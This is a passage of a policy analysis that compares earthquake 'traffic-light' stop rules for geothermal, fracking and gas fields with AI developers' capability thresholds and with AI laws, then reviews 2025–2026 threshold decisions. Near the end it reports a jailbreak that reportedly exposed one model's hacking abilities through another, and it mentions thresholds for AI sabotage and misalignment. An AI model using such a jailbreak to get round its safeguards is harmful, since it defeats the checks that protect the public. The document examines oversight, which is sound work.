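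| Preston New Road, England, second well, 2019 | 0.5, with a pause of at least 18 hours | 1.6 | Injection resumed two days later | 2.9, three days after the last injection |
| Helsinki, Finland, 2018 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Operator adjusted pumping; no red light | None larger |

At Basel, engineers wanted to use heat from rock five kilometres under the city to warm homes and generate electricity. They began pumping in water on 2 December 2006, about 11,500 cubic metres in total, and their instruments recorded more than 10,500 tiny earthquakes. The operator stopped pumping after a magnitude 2.6 earthquake on 8 December. A magnitude 3.4 earthquake followed, releasing about sixteen times as much energy, and homeowners claimed for a large amount of minor damage. *Basel Induced Seismicity* (Kraft, Herrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that a later risk study predicted further earthquakes of this size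 or larger if the project continued.

The operator at Basel responded promptly, but too late to prevent the earthquake. High-pressure water keeps spreading through the rock after the pumps stop, and can reach faults it had not reached before.

An earthquake at Pohang in April 2017 exceeded the red-light threshold by more than one unit of magnitude, but the operator injected more water in August and September. An earthquake on 15 November killed one person, put dozens in hospital and forced 1,700 people out of their homes. It caused more than $300 million of damage and released nearly 3,000 times as much energy as the one in April.

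At Preston New Road, near Blackpool, a company was fracturing shale for gas. An earlier well in the area had caused a magnitude 2.3 earthquake in 2011, after which the government set the red light, the level at which injection had to stop, at magnitude 0.5, which hardly anyone would feel. The operator then had to lower the pressure, check the well and wait 18 hours, and could continue if the regulator agreed (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023, *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK*).

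Earthquakes at the site's first well exceeded this limit six times in late 2018. At the second well, a magnitude 1.6 earthquake exceeded it on 21 August 2019. The company resumed on 23 August and completed the seventh of 47 planned stages. A magnitude 2.1 earthquake followed the next day, and a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck on 26 August, more than 72 hours after the last injection. The government suspended fracturing that November.

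Verdon and Bommer point out that the British protocol combined the lowest red-light threshold in use for fracturing with the mildest consequences for crossing it. Schultz and colleagues consider that red light a yellow light with a compulsory pause. A permanent stop at magnitude 0.5 would have prevented the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, but it would also have closed the first well in 2018 over tremors that few people noticed.

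At both Pohang and Preston New Road, the weak point was restarting after a halt. Verdon and Bommer think that a fault may remain easy to activate long after injection, and that magnitudes can then continue to grow from their earlier level. Letting the water flow back out might help, but they knew of no study showing this in practice. The British rule required an 18-hour quiet period, which was little evidence that the fault had become safer. A rule that requires a stop also needs to specify what must have changed before the operator can restart.

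Helsinki is the usual example of success. The designers of its traffic-light system set the red light at the magnitude that might cause cosmetic damage, and set separate limits for a hospital and several research laboratories. The amber light came on at magnitude 1.2, or at 1.0 if the ground moved faster than one millimetre per second. Requiring an earthquake as well as ground movement avoided false alarms from other vibrations. The operator pumped in about 18,000 cubic metres of water, more than at Basel, over 49 days, and slowed or paused whenever the earthquakes became too strong.

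No earthquake at Helsinki reached the red-light threshold, so the project did not test whether stopping operations limits earthquakes. It does suggest that gradual adjustments can limit them. But the rock there may have been less dangerous than at Basel, and nobody can repeat the project without the protocol to find out whether that explains the result.

### Why the red light has to be low

The relationship between small and large earthquakes, log N = a − bM, helps show how much margin a stop needs. If N earthquakes exceed magnitude m, the expected number above a higher magnitude M is

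N × 10^(−b(M − m)).

Suppose that b is 1 and that 50 earthquakes above magnitude 1 are still to come after operations stop. The expected number above magnitude 3 is then 50 × 10^(−2), or 0.5. If the earthquakes occur independently, the chance that none exceeds magnitude 3 is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. If houses start to crack at that magnitude, the operator has stopped too late to rule out damage, because there is still a 39 percent chance of at least one such earthquake.

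To bring the chance of a harmful earthquake after the stop down to about 5 percent, the expected number of harmful earthquakes has to fall to 0.05, which means only 5 earthquakes above magnitude 1 can follow the stop. A lower red light achieves this by making the operator stop sooner. With b equal to 1, the first earthquake above magnitude 1 usually occurs after about a tenth as much activity as the first above magnitude 2. If the number of earthquakes after the stop is roughly proportional to the number before it, lowering the red light by one magnitude unit makes a harmful earthquake after the stop about ten times less likely.

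The same law gives the chance that the largest earthquake will come after injection stops. Verdon and Bommer simulated 1,000 earthquakes during injection and 200 afterwards, all drawn from the same distribution. Each of the 1,200 is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest is among the last 200 is one in six. The chance that a later earthquake exceeds the earlier maximum by more than one unit of magnitude is about 2 percent.

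They then compared the simulation with 35 real cases of fracturing in Canada, the United States, China and the UK. In 26 percent of the cases, the largest earthquake came after injection ended. In 9 percent, it exceeded the earlier maximum by more than one magnitude unit, and the largest increase was 1.6. The real cases were worse than the simulation, though partly because researchers mostly publish cases with notable earthquakes.

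Magnitudes can also jump during injection, before operators have a reason to stop. In 60 percent of cases, the largest jump from one record-setting earthquake to the next was less than one magnitude unit. But four cases had jumps of more than two units, the largest being 2.7, and two others had no recorded warning. No case had both a large jump during injection and a large increase after it stopped. In 85 percent of cases, neither exceeded two units.

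Verdon and Bommer therefore recommend setting the red light 2 to 2.5 units below the magnitude to be avoided. By this standard, a red light at 4.0 guards against earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, although some buildings may already suffer minor damage at 4. No earthquake caused by fracturing in western Canada had exceeded magnitude 5, but Verdon and Bommer do not credit the traffic lights there, because several earthquakes above 4 struck before the rules existed. The geology may have kept the earthquakes from growing larger.

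A calculation like this is less useful for predicting when a large earthquake will strike. In *The effect of imposed production measures on gas extraction induced seismic risk*, Muntendam-Bos, Roest and de Waal (2017) applied the same law to Groningen and estimated a 26 percent yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 4 for the period around Huizinge, and about 4 percent after the cuts that began in 2014. These figures are sensible as averages over a year or more. But b had risen just before the two largest earthquakes, in 2006 and 2012, so the calculated chance of a large earthquake was low beforehand and rose sharply only afterwards. Muntendam-Bos and colleagues warn that this type of analysis could mislead anyone who uses it for short-term prediction.

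### Do strong earthquakes give warning?

*Traffic light systems* (Baisch, Koch and Muntendam-Bos, 2019) criticises traffic light protocols for relying on two assumptions that people rarely check: that smaller earthquakes precede the dangerous ones, and that changing or stopping the operation will prevent the dangerous ones. The paper examines a dozen geothermal injection projects and 26 Dutch gas fields, and finds that the assumptions held only in part.

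In the injection projects, earthquakes generally started small and became stronger as pumping continued, which gave some warning, but the largest often came after pumping had ended. The largest earthquake also tended to come late in the fracturing cases. Of those 35 cases, 24 had full records, and Verdon and Bommer found that in 17 of the 24 the largest earthquake fell in the second half of the sequence, more often than chance would explain.

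Some of the apparent surprises may come from poor monitoring. For a sequence near Septimus in western Canada, the first list of earthquakes showed no warning before the largest. Other researchers re-examined the recordings and found smaller earthquakes that the list had missed. Operators can only respond to warnings they detect in time, so a low red-light threshold is of little use unless the network can record earthquakes well below it.

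Earthquakes from gas extraction are harder to limit with such thresholds than those from injection. In some Dutch gas fields, the first detectable earthquake had a magnitude of 2.7 or higher. Muntendam-Bos and colleagues suggest that when a gas-bearing layer compacts unevenly, stress can build up along a large part of a fault at the same time, so the first slip may already involve a large area. Injection usually disturbs a small volume of rock around a well first, and the disturbance then spreads outwards.

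Baisch and colleagues found a link between the rate of extraction and the number of earthquakes in only one of the gas fields, the largest. A cut did make a difference at Groningen, where the earthquake rate in the centre of the field fell to about half its twelve-year average after NAM reduced extraction around Loppersum in 2014. The rate seemed to rise in the south-west, where NAM was extracting more to compensate, but there were too few earthquakes there to be sure. The other fields in the study may have had too few earthquakes to reveal a link, so cuts there might still work, but a regulator would have little evidence that they do.

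The time scales also differ. In the fracturing cases, the longest delay between the end of injection and a new largest earthquake was 23 days, while Groningen had a magnitude 3.4 earthquake more than two years after closure. A red light for a gas field therefore needs a margin for a much longer period of danger after production stops, and there is far less data for setting that margin.

Baisch and colleagues' criticism is strongest against a red light set at the magnitude it is supposed to prevent. Stopping can still reduce the number of later earthquakes, so the criticism does not show that stopping is pointless.

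### Working back from the harm

One response to these problems is to decide how much harm is acceptable, then calculate when to stop. In *Induced seismicity red-light thresholds for enhanced geothermal prospects in the Netherlands* (2022), Schultz, Muntendam-Bos and colleagues did this for possible geothermal wells across the country, using Groningen to judge what Dutch people would tolerate.

Their model assumes that an earthquake has reached the red light and the operator has stopped. It then draws the size of the largest earthquake still to come, which averages 0.68 units above the red light, and estimates the shaking at homes in the area. From this it calculates how many households would feel the earthquake, how many would find cracks in their walls, and the risk of death from a collapsing building. The researchers repeated the calculation 3,000 times for each location, varying the uncertain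 inputs.

To find the acceptable level of nuisance, the researchers compared the modelled effects of two earthquakes. They treated the magnitude 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge as intolerable, and a magnitude 3.4 earthquake in 1997 at Roswinkel, above a smaller gas field, as tolerable because it had not led to a change in policy. They set the limit for nuisance near the lower end of the range where the modelled effects of the two overlapped. This method didn't work as well for damage, because the Roswinkel earthquake had probably damaged about as many homes as the Huizinge one, so they chose a much stricter limit of one household with a visible crack. They set the limit for the risk of death at one in a million.

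The resulting red lights range from magnitude 1.8 to 3.0, typically about 2.4, and are lowest where the most people live. Nuisance determined the limit in most places, and the risk of death did not determine it in any important location.

For a hypothetical geothermal well at Huizinge, the magnitude limits were about 2.5 to 2.7 for damage and nuisance and 3.5 to 3.9 for the risk of death. A protocol that considered only deaths would have let unpleasant shaking reach roughly ten times as many households as the study's tolerance limit allowed. Groningen's safety norm had this weakness too, because it was also based only on the risk of death.

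The method makes the reasons for a limit visible, but it leaves a smaller safety margin than it appears to. The researchers based the limit on the median of their simulations, so once an earthquake has reached the red light, there is an even chance that its effects will exceed the chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that averages, which give more weight to rare disasters, would produce lower limits. They also report that their model predicted only about a tenth as many cases of slight damage as residents had reported.

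The level of shaking people will tolerate is even less certain. The Huizinge earthquake became a turning point only after SodM's warning and years of further damage. The researchers found similar tolerances in North America and suggest that people everywhere may tolerate about the same amount of shaking. The British study gives reason to doubt this, because people in Britain put up with earthquakes of up to magnitude 3.1 from coal mining for decades, but a magnitude 2.9 earthquake from fracturing was enough to stop an industry. Tolerance seems to depend a good deal on who causes the shaking and whether residents agreed to it.

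Schultz and colleagues used the same method to calculate a red light of about magnitude 1.7 for Preston New Road. The magnitude 1.6 earthquake of 21 August was just below that, so the company could still have carried out the injection that led to the 2.9. But there were already signs that the usual assumptions were too optimistic for this site. In a typical project, about 86 percent of earthquakes strike during injection. Only 48 percent did over the first six stages at this well, so the largest was about as likely to come after injection stopped as before.

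If the limit had fallen automatically as this became clear, it would have dropped by up to 0.4 magnitude units, and the magnitude 1.6 earthquake would have ended the project. The researchers worked this out with hindsight, and they say nobody yet knows how reliably one stage predicts the next. Still, the limit and the method for revising it can both be written down before work starts, so that the operator knows in advance what evidence would tighten the limit and has no room to negotiate it later.

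### A protocol for any source of earthquakes

SodM commissioned a more general approach, originally for the small Dutch gas fields. *A generic seismic risk protocol for energy production sites* (Grigoratos, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) presents this approach, which is designed to work without a detailed model of why a particular operation causes earthquakes. This makes it useful for new technologies, which have no such model.

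The calculation starts from the largest earthquake recorded and an estimate of the largest one possible. The next record earthquake must lie between the two, and the relative frequency of small and large earthquakes gives the probability of each size. The regulator then finds the magnitude at which nuisance, damage or the risk of death would become unacceptable. The red light is set at the recorded magnitude after which the next record would, on average, reach that unacceptable magnitude.

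If no earthquakes have been detected, the calculation uses the smallest magnitude that the network can reliably detect. An operator with poor instruments starts closer to the red light and can move further from it by installing better ones. This is a clever feature, because under most threshold schemes a company has more to lose than to gain from closer monitoring.

But the average next record leaves a small margin, since with b equal to 1 it is at most 0.43 units above the current record. If there is a new record after the red light, the chance that it exceeds the unacceptable magnitude can be as high as 37 percent. Grigoratos and colleagues suggest tightening the tolerances with a safety factor, which would help. They also explain that the protocol has no explicit allowance for earthquakes after a stop, because the existing models only cover short injection projects. This is a serious gap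 for gas fields, where the delay is longest.

The three approaches give very different limits. The table applies each to Groningen with hindsight, with the aim of avoiding another earthquake like the one at Huizinge. It assumes b = 1 and no safety factor for the generic protocol.

| Approach | Approximate red light | When Groningen would have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Two units below the harm (Verdon and Bommer) | 1.6 | 1991, with the first earthquake recorded in the field |
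| Dutch geothermal study (Schultz and colleagues) | 2.5 | By 1994 |
| Average next record (Grigoratos and colleagues) | 3.2 | 2006 |

None of these methods existed in 1991, and a government would hardly have closed the country's main gas field over its first recorded tremor. A stop in 2006 is more plausible. It would have come six years before the Huizinge earthquake, and production cuts took only months to affect the earthquakes, but a strong one could still have happened.

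Even under the generic protocol, that stop would not have been automatic, because operations at the red light must stop "at the discretion of the regulator". That may be enough for a small gas field, because little depends on keeping it open. At Groningen, the same clause would have allowed the authorities to weigh the earthquakes against the gas supply again.

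## Which thresholds do AI developers and laws set today?

Very few of the AI thresholds in force in late 2026 would make anyone stop developing or offering a model. Most require a developer to add safeguards, write a report or notify an authority. OpenAI's policy includes a halt to development, but OpenAI decides when it begins and what would end it. The European Union can require a company to withdraw a model, but European law doesn't specify any ability or incident that would oblige the Union to do so.

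### From one company's policy to a common practice

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer looks for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and what it will do if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks.

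The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

As written, this is closer to a shutdown threshold than anything Groningen had. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then.

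### Anthropic: twice the normal pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, so it depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. The fourth, for automated research and development, is the most precisely defined.

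Anthropic considers the fourth threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate means one year brings as much progress as two years used to bring. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

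Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate part of its indicator. Groningen's safety norm had the same difficulty, because the chance of dying in an earthquake also had to be modelled. Anthropic specified in July that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasonably wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but AI could do most of a company's research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as the overall pace did not rise enough.

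One good feature is that Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. In November 2026, it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

The policy pairs each threshold with two lists of responses: Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, the plans include keeping logs of all critical development work, using AI to search those logs for threats, investing in unusual ways of securing its models, and publishing the results with comments from an outside reviewer. The recommendations are far more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For instance, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

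When Anthropic acts alone, crossing a threshold leads to more safeguards and reporting. Its only firm commitments to delay a model are in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models in November.

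Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of the board's members. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days.

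Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers models past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, but can't block anything. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't assess whether the outcome was safe.

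Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead calls for an argument based on the best evidence available at the time. This avoids committing to specific tests, which go out of date quickly in this field. But it also prevents outsiders from looking up a result and saying that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, whereas anyone with the list of Groningen earthquakes could check whether there had been twenty.

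### OpenAI: a halt until the safeguards exist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold brings a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

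In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security measures good enough for such a model.

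OpenAI's rule for halting development is the strongest response in the three companies' frameworks. It also states what ends the halt, a point on which the traffic-light systems at Pohang and Preston New Road were weak. But OpenAI writes the standard that lets development resume, and outsiders have no say in whether that standard is good enough. The rule works mainly as an incentive to prepare, since a company that has its standard ready need not stop for long, or at all. That incentive is useful, because at Groningen nobody had a strong reason to build nitrogen plants before the emergency.

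OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends what level of safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. In early September 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

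For self-improvement, OpenAI defines Critical in two ways. The early sign is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The late sign is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would bring fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress before the late sign was met, so it would lag behind events, as the earthquake density did at Groningen.

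If progress without AI's help still ran at its 2024 rate, Anthropic's limit would be twice that rate and OpenAI's five times. Anthropic has the lower limit and the milder consequence, much as Britain combined the lowest red-light threshold for fracturing with the shortest stop. OpenAI's consequence is serious, but it would reach its limit much later. Neither the limits nor the consequences alone are therefore enough to judge which company is stricter.

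OpenAI also restricts which risks can have a threshold. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or impossible to repair. These conditions keep attention on catastrophes, but they would have excluded most of the harm in Groningen, which was cracked houses, fear and years of waiting for repairs. Developers handle lesser harms under other policies, so the exclusion doesn't prove that they neglect them.

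### Google DeepMind and the Shanghai framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model reaches one of them if it could fully automate the work of any one team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. This resembles the first of Anthropic's two tests, except that automating one team is enough.

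The framework relies on early warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level. A red light set well below the earthquake one wants to avoid follows the same idea, but Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the formula log N = a − bM for working out how large the margin should be. After an alert, its staff prepare a response plan. Before a general release they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and internal governance bodies decide whether it is convincing. If available safeguards are insufficient, Google DeepMind may put deployment or further development on hold, but the framework does not require it to.

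In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 that uses colours, as Groningen's protocol did. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not tolerate. The developer can release a model that is below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. It needs stronger safeguards for a model between the lines and should control who has access. It should suspend development, deployment or both if the model is past the red line. Red therefore has a clearer meaning than it did at Groningen, where the minister only had to consider what to do. But the framework only advises developers, and no authority enforces it.

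### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three American frameworks allow a company to do less if its competitors do less. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

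Anthropic has turned the question around and lists the situations in which it would delay a model past the automated-research threshold.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
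- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how far ahead it is or how good its competitors' safeguards are, and it expects to lack that information in many cases.

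Anthropic's justification is that the risk to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses and the others carry on, the ones with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. This is a serious argument, but each company applies it to itself. One developer can relax its safeguards because a second has done so, and a third can then point to both. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry.

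AI companies also lack the separation that existed between SodM and the Dutch minister. The same executives judge how dangerous a model is and whether competition justifies going ahead. Two Anthropic rules partly address this. The company's reports must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its own contribution to them is small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules would make it visible if Anthropic relaxed a threshold, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

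### What the law requires

A law can bind all developers in its territory at once, so in principle it could solve the problem that the competitor clauses respond to. But the laws now in force or about to take effect mostly just use size to decide which developers must manage and disclose their risks.

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for training compute, the total number of elementary calculations used to train a model. A computer that performs a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. Above this threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market or society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must also evaluate the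 model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Compute is useful as an indicator because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and there is little room for dispute about the result. But it measures what goes into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The relationship between the two also changes as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, then after about two years a developer could get the same ability from a tenth of the compute. Unless somebody lowered a compute limit over that time, a model just under it would be far more capable than one just under it two years before.

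Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework of their own. Signatories set their own risk levels and commit not to proceed if they judge a risk unacceptable. They must also send a first report on a serious incident within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Groningen's 2019 regulation gave NAM two weeks to report on any threshold crossing.

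Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No other law considered here gives an authority such a power over a model. The power is discretionary, much like the Dutch minister's power over extraction, and passing 10^25 operations doesn't trigger it. It applies only to the European market, so a developer could go on training and using the model elsewhere.

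California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a framework, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company this large.

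A company can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework, which in theory makes its voluntary promises binding, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to put their most ambitious promises in other documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework, so it is doubtful whether California could fine the company for breaking it.

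New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a stop rule, though with a vague limit. The state removed it when it amended the law to resemble California's.

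Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own framework, but not that it ignored a requirement to stop if the framework never included one.

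| Scheme | Indicator | Limit | Response rule | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's effect on the pace of AI research | Double the earlier pace, or AI able to replace all research staff | More safeguards and reports; delay in some competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Critical: working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
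| Google DeepMind | Ability to automate AI research | Full replacement of any such team at Google | Safety case before general release; a hold is possible | Internal governance bodies |
| Shanghai framework | Tests of dangerous abilities | Yellow and red lines | Controlled release after yellow, suspension after red | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission, which can fine developers and have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
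| California, SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general, through fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly the developer's size | 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | The state, through fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer's size | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | The state; auditors only report |

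The limits in the company rows are based on danger, but no outside authority enforces them. Outside authorities do enforce the limits in the legal rows, which are based only on size. A shutdown threshold would need to be based on danger and enforced by an outside authority.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and Murray work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They and their colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages they based it on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

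Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science. The gap between the best practices and the median company was greatest for governance, where the best practices added up to 75 percent and the median company scored 20. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices reached only 39 percent.

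Stelling and colleagues expected a framework to state in advance which safeguards each level of danger calls for, and to commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve them. Most frameworks fell well short of this. They qualified any pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most companies also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them beforehand.

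Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. A capability threshold in a stop rule is supposed to represent some level of risk, so if a company never states that level, nobody can check whether its threshold is too high. AI developers mostly describe unacceptable outcomes with words like "severe", so nobody can work back from them to a limit in the way the Dutch geothermal study did.

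The scores reflect only what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI's researchers helped write the standard they applied. Comparing AI companies with the nuclear industry is harsh, because AI's rules are a few years old. Anthropic's 34 percent is for an earlier policy. The company rewrote its framework in February 2026 and moved its strictest requirements into the recommendations for the industry. In a new assessment, it might gain points for the risk reports and outside reviews but lose points on halting.

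## What has happened when AI thresholds were reached or serious incidents occurred?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, AI developers several times concluded that a model had reached a capability threshold, or that they couldn't rule it out. Their written rules mostly called for stronger safeguards, which the developers added. Some activities were also stopped. US government action took two of Anthropic's models offline in one evening, OpenAI paused training and cancelled a model, and Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet. Of these stops, only OpenAI's training pause had much to do with a limit written beforehand, and the company itself decided how long that pause would last.

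### Safeguards in case of doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that none of its earlier models had needed. Under Level 2 of its policy at the time, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded them against simple theft. Level 3 added programs that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around those blocks, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, which makes a model harder to steal because its file is very large.

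Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need level 3. But its policy required level 3 for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company couldn't yet confirm was far enough below it. Anthropic called its decision to apply level 3 proactive, though under a strict reading of this rule it had little choice. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at level 2, according to the two models' shared system card.

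Under this rule, uncertainty was a reason for caution, whereas at Groningen in 2013 it was the minister's reason for commissioning studies while extraction rose. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the new protections because it expected a coming model to need them, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. When the doubt arose, the protections were ready and Anthropic could still release the model.

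OpenAI took similar steps in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

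These are the best examples of AI thresholds working as written. They were also fairly easy cases, because the extra safeguards used some computing power and annoyed some legitimate users, but nobody had to give up a product. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the company still decided whether its own model met it.

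### Two models offline in an evening

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users, including among its own staff, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

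*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable. Anthropic thought the jailbreak worked only in one narrow case and that the same method would work on competitors' models, which the order did not cover. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government applied this standard to everyone.

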